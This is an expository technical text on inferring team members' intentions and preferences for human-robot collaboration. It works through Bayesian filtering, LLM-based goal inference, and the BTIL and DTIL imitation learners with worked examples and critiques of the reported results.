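A person can have a large intention and a small one at once, such as asking for help and reaching for a particular tool. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) run a filter for each level of intention and pass information between the levels. In their task, a person lines up four pairs of wire connectors and a robot arm pushes each pair together. Sometimes a push fails, and the person then takes hold of the arm and guides it. The upper level of the intention tree records whether the person is working alongside the robot or wants to guide it. The lower level records where the person's hand might be going. There are five possible targets under "working alongside", the four pairs and a supply area, and only one under "guiding", the arm.

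The calculation goes up the tree and then down. Suppose a hand moves towards pair 2, which is close to the arm. The observer gives "working alongside" a probability of 0.9, spread evenly over its five places, and guiding a probability of 0.1. The movement has a likelihood of 0.5 if the hand is going to pair 2, 0.05 for each of the other four places and 0.7 if it is going to the arm. On the way up, the likelihood of "working alongside" is the average over its five places, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. The probability of guiding is then 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.14) = 0.36. On the way down, the observer divides the remaining 0.64 among the five places in proportion to their likelihoods, which gives pair 2 a probability of 0.46. Pair 2 is the most likely target, but a 0.36 probability of guiding is high if the robot is about to move towards somebody's hand.

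The filter runs 30 times a second and assumes that the person keeps an intention from one update to the next with probability 0.99. This implies that intentions last only 3.3 seconds on average, so the system adds waiting rules. It registers that a person is working on a pair only after the probability of this has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds.

Fast updating can also make the observer overconfident. Suppose each of the 30 camera frames in one second of movement favours one target by only 1.2 to 1. If the observer treats the frames as independent evidence, the full second favours that target by 237 to 1. Huang and colleagues had a related problem when they predicted each wrist position from the exact previous measurement. The prediction errors were unrealistically small and the filter overreacted, so they used looser predictions.

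Ten people worked with four versions of the robot, six times each. As the arm approaches a hand that seems to be requesting guidance, the full version also uses a second tree to test whether the hand is actually heading somewhere else, and withdraws the arm if so. In runs with the full version, the arm withdrew or should have withdrawn 0.86 times on average, compared with 1.74 genuine recoveries, so about a third of the apparent requests for guidance were false. In runs with at least one false request, people's effort was 9 joules with this check and 20 without it.

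In one trial analysed frame by frame, the inferred intention was right 90.0% of the time for the target, 87.8% for the upper level and 95.5% for the self-check, though a single trial is weak evidence of how the tracker does in general. Runs with the full version took longer than runs in which the person guided the arm throughout (167 seconds against 64), but they took less effort (9 joules against 32). A robot that worked alone took 103 seconds but left 1.84 connectors per run unassembled, because nobody could correct it.

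### Combining words with movement

People often say something about what they want, though rarely enough to settle it. Speech fits into the same calculation as one more likelihood:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

Suppose the three boxes are at the top left, bottom left and top right. Alice steps left and says "the top one". She would take that step with probability 0.4 if she wanted either left box and 0.05 if she wanted the right one. She would say those words with probability 0.6 if she wanted either top box and 0.1 if she wanted the bottom one. The step alone gives each left box a probability of 0.47, and the words alone give each top box 0.46. Together, they give the top-left box 0.77, the bottom-left box 0.13 and the top-right box 0.10.

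*CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes CLIPS, a method that uses a large language model to score how likely an instruction would be under each candidate plan, and inverse planning to interpret the actions. It uses a language model because nobody can list in advance the probability of every sentence under every goal. Combining the two sources of evidence assumes that they are independent given the goal. This assumption fails when a team member points while saying "that one", because the meaning of the words depends on the gesture.

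Other systems leave the whole inference to the language model. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested how well this works with unclear requests. In their grid puzzles, a simulated person wants one of several gems behind coloured doors. The person walks part of the way and asks for help, and an agent has to infer which gem they want and bring the right keys. Of the 20 puzzles, 8 have clear instructions, 6 have incomplete ones and 6 have ambiguous ones. In one puzzle, the person stops at a red door and asks for "a red key for this door", but the gem is behind two red doors, so the agent should bring two keys.

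The agent, Tomcat, ran on three language models that newer ones have since overtaken. One version had two solved puzzles as background, and the other had seven examples with the reasoning spelled out, plus some extra rules. Fifty-two students each did ten puzzles with the same background as the first version.

| Agent | Goal inferred, two solved puzzles | Goal inferred, seven reasoned examples |
|---|---|---|
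| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | Not tested |

Saad and colleagues conclude that the two larger models performed comparably to people when given the reasoned examples, but the evidence is weak. With 20 puzzles, 85% means 17 correct, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The students also never saw the seven examples. And one of the extra rules explicitly told the agent to infer which gem the person wanted, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement.

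Given only two solved puzzles as examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 often took a request literally. When asked to unlock a red door, they treated that as the whole task, although a blue door also blocked the way to the gem. DeepSeek-R1 fetched one key when two were needed and wrongly explained that walls blocked the way to the second. The students had most trouble with "Can you go get the red key?" There were two red keys, one locked behind a blue door, and the person was already walking towards the blue key. Only 56% of the students worked out the plan, while the two larger models inferred it once they had the reasoned examples. The models also too often judged instructions to be ambiguous. GPT-4o recognised every unclear instruction in its better version, but it still labelled some clear ones unclear and was right on 75% of the puzzles.

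### Goals that nobody has listed

All the calculations so far start from a list of possible goals, but goals can be hard to list in advance. In a kitchen, for example, the same ingredients can become many different dishes. One response is to let a language model propose candidates, score them against what the person has done, drop those that no longer fit and add new ones. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model for the scoring in a way that follows inverse planning, although its candidates come from a given set. The model first predicts what the person would do under each candidate goal. In a second request, it compares those predictions with what the person did, and the resulting scores serve as likelihoods.

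A good scorer should also give every goal the same score when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. A language model did this in an example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), where its only evidence was one uninformative move in a block-stacking puzzle. But a score cannot always be used as a likelihood. If the model scores the entire history at every step, the observer must not multiply that score into a probability that already reflects the history. For example, counting Alice's first step to the left twice would raise the probability from 0.80 to 0.94 without any new evidence.

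*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, called BALI, for a robot that helps with cooking. The person says roughly what they want, such as "something sweet and healthy", and starts work. After each action, a language model updates a one-sentence summary of the situation and a ranked list of possible dishes. The robot then looks a few moves ahead and picks an action that suits the most likely dishes.

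BALI can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough. It measures uncertainty by the *entropy* of its probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all the candidates are equally likely. It asks when the entropy divided by its maximum exceeds a threshold. With two dishes at 0.5 each, this ratio is 1, and at 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.47. The threshold jumps after each question and then gradually falls.

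The test used 967 simulated runs. In each run, a simulated cook made one of 30 recipes, which averaged 22.7 steps, and stated two preferences consistent with that recipe. The robot did not have the list of recipes. The comparison included GOOD, an earlier method that infers open-ended goals from conversation alone. GOOD prompts a language model to play the user under each candidate goal, then updates each goal's probability according to how well the user's actual words fit it.

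| Method | Best guess correct | Correct dish in top three | Unneeded steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| GOOD (words only) | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, smaller model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

Using actions as well as words barely improved the robot's best guess, but it made the robot much less likely to overlook the right dish altogether. It also cut unneeded steps by more than half, partly because BALI plans ahead and GOOD does not. The best guess improved greatly when the robot asked questions, an average of 1.9 per run. With questions, the last wrong guess reportedly came within the first 6–7% of the run, which is hard to reconcile with the best guess being wrong more than a fifth of the time.

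The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, the two difficulties that most of the filtering example dealt with. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot and members of their own research group, who had to say each action aloud. In one trial, a participant asked for something quick and began a smoothie, and the robot started blending before all the ingredients had been added. Each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute, and Alice might reach the other box in that time.

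*MindZero* avoids most of that calculation by training a language model to output hypotheses about a person's goals and beliefs, each with a probability, without working through the planning for each one. This is faster, but the observer can no longer trace a strange conclusion to the assumed probability that produced it, as one can with the 0.05 in the example of the removed box.

### Finding disagreements in a team's conversation

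Where a team talks constantly and moves little, speech may be almost all the evidence there is. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, use a language model to keep a running record of each member's beliefs, goals and commitments as they speak, and then compare the records. They distinguish four kinds of discrepancy, which would look like this in the box task:

- In a *belief contradiction*, Alice thinks the top-left box is next and Rob thinks it is not.
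- In an *omission*, Rob knows that someone has removed a box and nothing indicates that Alice does.
- A *false belief* conflicts with the known facts, as when Alice says the removed box is still there.
- An *unsupported belief* is one that nobody can check, such as Alice's impression that the floor is slippery near the truck.

Twenty pairs played four eight-minute levels of a search game. One player had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, and the other had strong binoculars but no descriptions, so they had to talk. The program found 1,447 discrepancies, between 44 and 176 per pair, and most were omissions. False beliefs and unsupported beliefs were rare, each usually occurring no more than twice in a level.

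Omissions are in the majority, but this result calls for caution. The program infers an omission when a member's role implies that they should know something but what they have said does not reflect it. Alice may have watched someone take the box away and seen no need to mention it. The rule catches dangerous gaps in a surgical team's knowledge, but it also counts everything that teammates rightly leave unsaid as an omission.

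Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then averaged each pair's discrepancies over the first three levels to predict the number in the fourth. The predictions correlated with the actual numbers at 0.56. They point out that this could simply mean that some pairs have more discrepancies than others at every level, in which case the earlier levels would not show how a pair's misunderstandings develop.

Their check on the detector is weaker still. Of the two pairs they scored, the one with fewer discrepancies confirmed seeing 8 of 19 target details and the other confirmed 5, and neither found the hardest target. With two pairs, the one with fewer discrepancies would score higher half the time by chance. A separate study of the detector, which Kowalyshyn and Scheutz describe as under review, reportedly found that it updated the members' mental models as well as human annotators did.

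## Learning the behaviour model from partly labelled demonstrations

In the filtering example, Alice was assumed to move towards her target with probability 0.8 and change it with probability 0.1. For a real team, the observer has to estimate these probabilities from recordings. If every step were labelled with an intention, the observer could count how often each action occurs under each intention. But labels are scarce, and in a run without them the observer needs the intentions to estimate the behaviour model while also needing the model to infer the intentions.

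Two algorithms by Seo and Unhelkar alternate between these estimates until the estimates stop changing. The Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL, 2022) keeps tables of counts and learns from recordings alone. The Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL, 2025) uses neural networks and also needs a simulator to run the learned behaviour models during training.

### Priors and counts

For each combination of task state and intention, BTIL represents what it has learned about a member's policy as a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Each action has one parameter, which works much like a count. When Alice goes left in a labelled step, the parameter for "left" goes up by 1.

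The starting values of the parameters are the prior. Seo and Unhelkar use 1.2 per action in the box task and 1.01 in the clean-up task. BTIL's final estimate is the most probable policy, which it finds by subtracting 1 from each parameter and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the data contain one labelled step for a given state and intention, in which Alice went left. With a starting value of 1.2, her estimated probability of going left there is 1.2 / 2.2, or 55%. With 1.01, it is 95%. If the data contain no such step, all six actions get a probability of 1/6 under either prior.

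BTIL learns the intention dynamics in the same way, with a starting value of 1.01 for each possible next intention. A full table for the box task would need 1.37 trillion numbers per member, or more than 5 terabytes of memory, because the next intention can depend on the states before and after the step and on both members' actions. Seo and Unhelkar therefore leave out the state after the step, which reduces the table to about 35 million numbers. This loses no information if the earlier state and the actions determine the later state.

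A few thousand recorded steps still leave most of that table empty. Where it is empty, each of the five next intentions has a probability of 0.2, so the model gives Alice an 80% chance of changing her intention in any unfamiliar situation. A prior that favoured keeping the current intention would be more realistic.

### One round of learning

BTIL divides each unlabelled step among the possible intentions. If there is a 0.3 probability that Alice wanted the left box when she took a step, that step adds 0.3 to the counts for the left box. Each round has three parts:

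1. BTIL adds up the steps, giving labelled ones full weight and unlabelled ones their current fractional weights. For a state s, intention x and action a, the new parameter is w(s, x, a) = u(a) + Σ q(x at step t), where u(a) is the starting value, q is the weight, and the sum runs over all steps at which the member took action a in state s.
2. It goes through each run forwards and backwards, as in smoothing, to find how well each intention fits the actions before and after every step. The results are the forward and backward messages.
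3. It multiplies the two messages to get new weights for the intentions at each step. A similar product over two neighbouring steps gives the weight of each possible change of intention, which goes into the counts for the dynamics.

Suppose Alice has only two actions, going left and going right. For a certain state, the labelled runs and the prior together give counts of 4 left and 2 right when she wants the left box, and 2 left and 4 right when she wants the right box. Her mean probability of going right is 0.333 in the first case and 0.667 in the second. In an unlabelled run, she passes through this state and goes right, and nothing else in the run indicates which box she wants.

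To find the weights, BTIL averages the logarithm of each probability over the Dirichlet distribution and takes the exponential, instead of using these means directly. This gives 0.28 for the left box and 0.64 for the right, so the left box gets a weight of 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.64), or 0.3, and the right box gets 0.7. Adding 0.3 to the left box's count of right moves raises the mean probability of going right from 2 / 6 = 0.333 to 2.3 / 6.3 = 0.365. For the right box, the mean rises from 0.667 to 4.7 / 6.7 = 0.701.

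The new counts change the weights slightly, so BTIL repeats the calculation. The left box's weight is 0.316 in the second round and settles at 0.318 after a few more. In a real dataset, thousands of weights change at once. BTIL stops when the *evidence lower bound*, a score for how well the current estimates explain the data, no longer improves.

The rest of the run usually helps. If Alice lifts the left box soon afterwards, her later actions might be nine times as likely if she wanted it all along. The weight of the left box would then rise from 0.30 to 0.80, although the step went the other way. But the unlabelled runs are interpreted in each round with the model from the previous round, so an early mistake can reinforce itself, and different starting weights may lead to different results.

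### What the messages cost

BTIL's messages cover every combination of the members' intentions, and each pass computes a term for every move from one combination to another. With |X| intentions, n members and h steps, the amount of computation grows in proportion to h|X|²ⁿ. Two members with five intentions each have 25 combinations, which gives 25 × 25 = 625 terms per step. Four members have 625 combinations, which gives 390,625 terms per step, or about 27 million for a run of 68 steps.

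A programmer can avoid most of this computation. Members in BTIL's model influence each other only through what is in the recording, so the sum over all combinations splits into a separate sum for each member and gives the same answer. This takes 25 terms per member at each step, or 50 for two members and 100 for four. DTIL runs its inference this way, one member at a time. The larger calculation is necessary only if the model links the members' intentions directly.

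### Two measures of success

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how far a learned policy is from the true one. For two sets of action probabilities P and Q with average M = (P + Q) / 2, it is

½ Σ P(a) log(P(a) / M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a) log(Q(a) / M(a))

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common. If Alice goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, a learned probability of 0.7 for "left" gives a divergence of 0.010, and one of 0.5 gives 0.073.

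Seo and Unhelkar average this divergence over combinations of state and intention, weighting each by how often it occurs in the training data. Combinations that never occur there don't count, so a low divergence shows only that the policy is accurate in familiar situations. Seo and Unhelkar nevertheless describe the result as a test over the entire state space. Researchers can calculate the divergence only for simulated team members, whose true policies they know.

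*Normalised Hamming distance* is the share of steps at which the inferred intention differs from the true or reported one. If Alice's intentions were left, left, right, right and the algorithm infers left, left, left, right, the distance is 0.25. Seo and Unhelkar infer each member's sequence of intentions with the Viterbi algorithm.

### Results on simulated teams

Seo and Unhelkar simulated 200 training runs and 100 test runs of each task. In the first set of tests, they gave every method the true intention dynamics and 20 labelled runs to learn from. The comparison methods included behaviour cloning, with a separate network for each labelled intention, and MA-GAIL, a multi-agent form of *adversarial imitation learning*. MA-GAIL trains one network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrators', and trains the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. The table shows the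 results for Alice.

| Method | Box task: divergence | Box task: intention error | Clean-up: divergence | Clean-up: intention error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Known dynamics* | | | | |
| Uniform policy | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Behaviour cloning, 20 labelled runs | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| MA-GAIL, 20 labelled runs | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| BTIL, 20 labelled runs | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
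| BTIL, 180 unlabelled runs added | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| *Unknown dynamics* | | | | |
| Uniform policy | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| BTIL, 20 labelled runs | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| BTIL, 180 unlabelled runs added | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

In the box task with known dynamics, the 20 labelled runs halved the divergence of the learned policy, from 0.14 to 0.07. Yet BTIL inferred Alice's intentions no better than a uniform policy did, with an error of 0.30 against 0.29. The uniform policy does so well because the dynamics alone can reveal a lot about intentions, such as that someone who has just picked up a box will now want to put it down. Without the dynamics, the uniform policy's error was 0.72. Adding 180 unlabelled runs reduced BTIL's error to 0.15.

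The lower part of the table is closer to real use, because nobody knows a person's intention dynamics in advance. In these results, the unlabelled runs again improved the learned policy in the box task but hardly changed the intention error (0.31 to 0.30 for Alice and 0.35 to 0.33 for Rob). BTIL seems to have learned from them how members act on an intention, but little about when they change it. The prior's assumption that members usually change their minds in unfamiliar situations may partly explain this. In the clean-up task, the unlabelled runs reduced the error from 0.54 to 0.42.

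In the clean-up task, behaviour cloning inferred intentions better than BTIL did from the same 20 runs. Seo and Unhelkar attribute this partly to the looser coordination the task requires. In a further test with known dynamics, they gave BTIL labels for all 200 box runs. The policy was more accurate than with 20 labelled and 180 unlabelled runs, but the error in inferring Alice's intentions was slightly higher, at 0.18. They give no range for this figure, so the difference in error may be due to chance.

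### Results on people

Seo and Unhelkar trained BTIL on two thirds of the runs in their human data and tested it on the rest. BTIL also had to learn the dynamics.

| Share of training labels used | Box task: intention error | Clean-up: intention error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Random guessing | 0.72 | 0.77 |

With 44 box runs for training, 20% of the labels means about nine labelled runs. At roughly 15 reports per run, participants would have to answer about 130 prompts, compared with about 660 for the full set. The observer gets about 14 steps wrong in an average run of 68 steps, compared with about 10 with all the labels. For many purposes, the reduction in prompts is worth the extra errors, but it is less worthwhile if those errors fall when people change their targets, and the average error does not show whether they do.

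Random guessing is also a weak comparison. An observer could assume that anyone carrying a box is heading for the flag and anyone else for the nearest box. This rule needs no training, and Seo and Unhelkar did not test one like it. Some of BTIL's accuracy may come from the website's rule that tied lifts and drops to the reported destination.

In their coaching study, Seo and colleagues trained BTIL on their human runs with 30% of the labels. They then fixed one intention at a time, simulated the learned policy 1,000 times, and counted how often it completed the intended subtask within 20 steps. On average, it did so 79% of the time in the box task and 58% in the flood task.

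The learned model of Alice reached the truck 99.6% of the time when that was her target, but completed the subtask only 69–75% of the time when her target was one of the three boxes. In the flood task, success ranged from 88% for the city hall to 38% for the campsite. Most failed runs in both tasks completed no subtask, and only 3.7% of all runs in the flood task completed the wrong one. BTIL had therefore mostly matched each intention to the right place, but the policy it learned often failed to reach it.

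Such failures add up if a program has to do the whole job. A box run has three trips to a box and three to the truck. If success on each trip were independent, the learned policy would complete all six within their time limits in only 37% of runs. This matters less for a coach, since people do the work.

### The Deep Team Imitation Learner

BTIL's tables become too large to manage in larger tasks. In the limited-view box task, each member can have about a million different observations. A table also can't list every position measured on a continuous scale. Like behaviour cloning, BTIL learns nothing about states that the demonstrators never reached.

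DTIL, which Seo and Unhelkar published in 2025, replaces the tables with two networks per member. One gives the policy π(a | o, x), where o is what the member currently observes. The other gives ζ(x | o, x⁻), the probability of the next intention x given the observation and the previous intention x⁻. DTIL repeats three steps:

1. It infers the intentions in the unlabelled runs, choosing the single most probable sequence for each member. Unlike BTIL, it does not divide a step among several intentions.
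2. It collects *rollouts*, which are runs that the learned team members carry out in a simulator.
3. It adjusts the networks so that the rollouts match the demonstrations more closely.

The third step compares *occupancy measures*, which give the share of time a member spends in each situation, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(o, a, x, x⁻) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(o, a, x and x⁻ occur at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that in the demonstrations Alice spends 10% of her time midway between two boxes and wanting the left one, and that she steps left in 80% of those cases. The occupancy of that step is 0.08, and dividing it by 0.10 gives the policy's probability of stepping left, 0.8.

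A learned Alice might also step left there with probability 0.8, but spend 30% of her time stuck in a corner that the demonstrators never entered. Behaviour cloning can't correct this, but occupancy matching can, because it compares how much time she and the demonstrators spend in each state. The algorithm uses rollouts to find which earlier actions lead to the corner, and makes those actions less likely.

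DTIL doesn't match the full measure directly. For each member i, it reduces the sum of two differences:

D(ρᵢ(o, a, x) ‖ ρ_E(o, a, x)) + D(ρᵢ(o, x, x⁻) ‖ ρ_E(o, x, x⁻))

Here ρ_E is the demonstrators' measure, and D is zero only when the two measures are equal. The first part concerns how the member acts on an intention, and the second how they choose the next one. Seo and Unhelkar prove that if both differences are zero for every member, the full measures match too. They also prove that only one behaviour model produces a given full measure when the teammates' models are fixed.

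Each part is now an ordinary imitation problem. To learn the policy, DTIL treats the observation and intention together as the state. To learn the dynamics, it treats the observation and previous intention as the state and the next intention as the action. It solves both problems with IQ-Learn, an existing algorithm that learns a value for each action and usually trains more stably than adversarial methods.

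### What the convergence theorem assumes

According to the theorem, the difference between the learned and estimated occupancy measures does not increase from one round to the next, provided that the networks' outputs change smoothly with their parameters and each update is small. The theorem also assumes that the two factored measures give nearly the same estimate of the demonstrators' full measure, and that this estimate agrees with what the current model implies about the intentions behind the recorded actions.

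This agreement may be hard to reach when the recordings are ambiguous. If Alice's first steps fit two boxes equally well, DTIL still chooses one of them for that run. The proof also relies on approximations that hold only for small changes.

The difference can't fall below zero, so if it never increases, it must level off. Seo and Unhelkar conclude that DTIL reaches a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve, but a quantity that never increases can level off before reaching one. A good match does not guarantee that the intentions have the right names. When Seo and Unhelkar trained DTIL without labels on a task with three conveyor belts, the learned member mostly went to a different belt under each hidden state, but states 2 and 3 were swapped, which a few labels can fix.

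### Reward and intention accuracy

Seo and Unhelkar tested DTIL only on simulated demonstrators. They used 50 training runs and 100 test runs for the box, flood and conveyor-belt tasks. In the conveyor-belt tasks, two members must do jobs at two or three places, and neither makes progress while both are at the same place.

The most informative comparison is with *Independent IQ-Learn*, which trains each member separately with the same matching method but without hidden states. MA-OptionGAIL is an adversarial method that includes hidden states. The table shows the average reward over three training runs. In the box task, −99 means finishing in 99 steps and −150 means running out of time. In the flood task, the reward is the number of people rescued.

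| Method | Box task | Flood | Two belts | Three belts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −99 | 4.6 | 24.1 | 28.7 |
| Behaviour cloning | −150 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| MA-GAIL | −150 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| Independent IQ-Learn | −107 | 5.6 | 14.7 | 27.8 |
| BTIL | −150 | 0.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| MA-OptionGAIL, no labels | −150 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| MA-OptionGAIL, 20% of labels | −150 | 3.8 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
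| DTIL, no labels | −108 | 5.4 | 16.8 | 27.0 |
| DTIL, 20% of labels | −99 | 4.9 | 21.6 | 27.3 |

Without labels, DTIL did no better than Independent IQ-Learn on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, with two belts, its lead was small compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviation 5.9). So adding hidden states did not by itself clearly improve reward. Seo and Unhelkar suggest that these tasks are simple enough for an imitator to do well by learning one good way of working.

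Labels made a larger difference. With 20% of the labels, DTIL matched the demonstrators' average in the box task and came close in the task with two belts. Independent IQ-Learn cannot use the labels because it has no hidden states to attach them to.

A higher reward doesn't always mean better imitation. In the flood task, Independent IQ-Learn rescued 5.6 people on average, one more than the demonstrators did. That would be useful in a rescue robot, but it makes the learned policy a worse model of how the demonstrators worked. Adding labels reduced DTIL's reward from 5.4 to 4.9, closer to the demonstrators' 4.6.

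The two methods also performed similarly in simulated battles from the video game *StarCraft II*, where teams of five fought five enemies. Both won 47% of battles in each of two settings, while the demonstrators won 55% and 60%. DTIL earned slightly more reward. The results show that hidden states can be included without harming performance. However, this experiment could not test whether DTIL recovers intentions, because the demonstrators did not follow subtasks.

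Seo and Unhelkar trained each method on 20% of the labels, then measured the share of steps at which it inferred the right subtask. Each pair of figures contains one figure for each of the two team members.

| Task | Guessing | MA-OptionGAIL | BTIL | DTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box task | 0.25 | 0.35, 0.46 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.78, 0.78 |
| Flood | 0.25 | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.53, 0.62 | 0.61, 0.57 |
| Two belts | 0.50 | 0.61, 0.63 | Not tested | 0.75, 0.75 |
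| Three belts | 0.33 | 0.49, 0.68 | Not tested | 0.78, 0.72 |

BTIL was clearly better at inferring intentions in the box task, with an accuracy of 0.90 against 0.78 for the first member, even though its own team never finished the job. When BTIL infers an intention, it interprets actions that a demonstrator took, and it can use the rest of the run to do so. Doing the task is harder because BTIL has to choose the actions itself, and its choices can lead to situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Fifty runs of about 99 steps contain around 5,000 observations per member, or at most 0.5% of the million that are possible. For the rest, BTIL's table gives every action the same probability, so the learned member acts at random.

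The reward a model earns is a poor guide to how accurately it infers people's intentions. In the flood task, neither algorithm had a clear advantage in inferring intentions, and each was wrong about 40% of the time.

DTIL's better task performance depends on practice. In the box and flood tasks, this practice could take up to 100,000 simulated steps, or 1,000 runs of 100 steps. Seo and Unhelkar saw overfitting in the flood task, so more practice did not always help.

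### Later methods and the lack of replication

Newer work has mostly focused on teams that act well. *MIMIC-D* (2025) trains a *diffusion model* for each member, a network that turns random noise into a sequence of actions in small steps. The members train together with a shared measure of error, but each acts on its own observations. The method is meant for demonstrations in which teams coordinate in several ways, such as two members both going left in some runs and right in others. It could be useful where nobody has listed the intentions, though an analyst would still have to interpret what it learned.

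One person cannot easily steer a whole team of robots at once, so *R2BC* (2025) learns from demonstrations in which the person controls one robot at a time. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from policies learned this way and improves them using a known team reward. This can make a better team, but training for reward can also move the policies away from what the demonstrators did, so the improved policies may be a less reliable guide to what Alice intended.

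In *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, Sun and Murphey (2025) first learn how each member behaves individually and then estimate how the members respond to one another. In a simulated navigation task with five agents, their method performed about as well as the true interactive policy after 50 demonstrations. Sun and Murphey describe these results as preliminary.

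No one appears to have published an independent replication of BTIL or DTIL as of October 2026. The comparisons above come from the group that developed both algorithms, and its human data come from short web tasks with an artificial partner. The reported accuracies may not hold for two people working together in person.

### Choosing a method

BTIL is the better starting point for an analyst who has recordings of a small task with countable states and wants to know what people intended. It needs no simulator, and it did well on human data with a fifth of the labels. The analyst should keep the final counts as well as the learned policy, because the counts show which probabilities are based on many steps and which come mostly from the prior.

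DTIL suits larger tasks, continuous positions and limited views, if a reasonably accurate simulator exists. It is also the better choice if the learned model has to act as a teammate with interpretable intentions, in which case labelling some runs is worthwhile even if the version trained without labels already achieves a good reward.

If only performance matters, Independent IQ-Learn is simpler than unlabelled DTIL and did about as well. Behaviour cloning with one policy per intention is a simple alternative when every step has a label and members need little coordination, as the clean-up results show.

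Neither algorithm works well for a large task with no simulator, such as real surgery. The researcher can sometimes reduce the state to a few features, such as the phase of the operation and how much of a drug the patient has received, and then use BTIL. The tables are then small enough to fill, but BTIL will treat any behaviour that depends on the omitted details as randomness or a change of intention.

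## Estimating what each team member prefers

A preference explains Alice's habit of starting with the farthest box through one number that applies in every run, such as how many extra steps she will accept to start there. A learned behaviour model can also predict the habit, but stores it as separate probabilities for each state.

A recording contains much less evidence about preferences than about intentions. In a run with three boxes, Alice chooses among three, then between two, and then has to take the last, so she makes only two choices in about 70 steps. If she walks 20 steps to the first box, all 20 reflect a single choice. An observer who counts each step as new evidence of her preferences will become far too confident.

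There is some evidence that people's preferences carry over from one task to another. In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) learned people's preferences in one assembly task and used them to improve predictions of each person's next action in another.

A lasting preference can produce changing behaviour. *Context Matters* (2025) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to keep away from a stove. The distance hardly matters when the stove is cold, although the person's desire for safety hasn't changed. If the modeller leaves the stove's temperature out of the task state, the person will seem to have a weak preference or to keep changing their mind.

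### How many steps a preference is worth

The clean-up task suits this calculation better than the box task, because one person can carry a bag alone. Suppose Alice can take a bag beside her or one by the window, which costs two extra steps. She takes the one by the window 70% of the time. With the softmax from inverse planning, the probability of that choice is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w − c)))

where c is the extra cost in steps, w is what the window bag is worth to her in steps, and β is her sensitivity, meaning how reliably she picks the better option. Rearranging gives w = c + ln(P / (1 − P)) / β.

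Her preference is worth 2 + 0.85 = 2.85 steps if her sensitivity is 1, and 3.69 steps if it is 0.5. Two people who both choose the window bag 70% of the time may therefore value it differently, because a careless person with a stronger preference can make the same choices as a careful person with a mild one.

Changing the number of extra steps makes it possible to estimate the preference and the sensitivity separately. Suppose the experimenter moves the bag so that getting it requires four extra steps instead of two, and Alice now takes it half the time. A softmax gives even odds only when the two options are equally good, so her preference must be worth 4 steps. The original 70% then gives a sensitivity of 0.85 / (4 − 2) = 0.42.

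Two detour lengths are just enough to calculate both numbers, so testing the model requires a third. The model predicts that Alice will take the window bag 30% of the time when it requires six extra steps. If she still takes it half the time, she may be choosing at random once the detour gets long, and a softmax is the wrong description.

The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the percentages. If the true figure at four steps is 45%, the preference is worth 3.6 steps, and if it is 55%, 4.6 steps. Measuring a 70% share to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 choices, or 40 runs with two real choices in each. Asking the person may be easier. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that plans when to ask about preferences, when to request skills and when to request help over a series of tasks,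 to keep the person's total effort low.

### When a teammate has already chosen

These calculations assume that both bags were available. Suppose Alice's preference stays the same, but Rob takes the window bag first in 30% of runs, leaving her the other one. She then takes the window bag in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of runs rather than 70%, and an observer who ignores Rob would estimate her preference at 1.9 steps instead of 4. If Rob takes the near bag first in 40% of runs, and never the window bag, her share of window bags rises to 82% and the estimate to 5.6 steps.

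The observer should therefore use only the choices in which Alice had an alternative. But Rob can influence her before he picks anything up. If she sees him walking to the window and leaves the bag there for him, the observer could mistake her belief about his target for a dislike of the bag. The observer needs to consider Rob's position and direction when deciding which choices were free.

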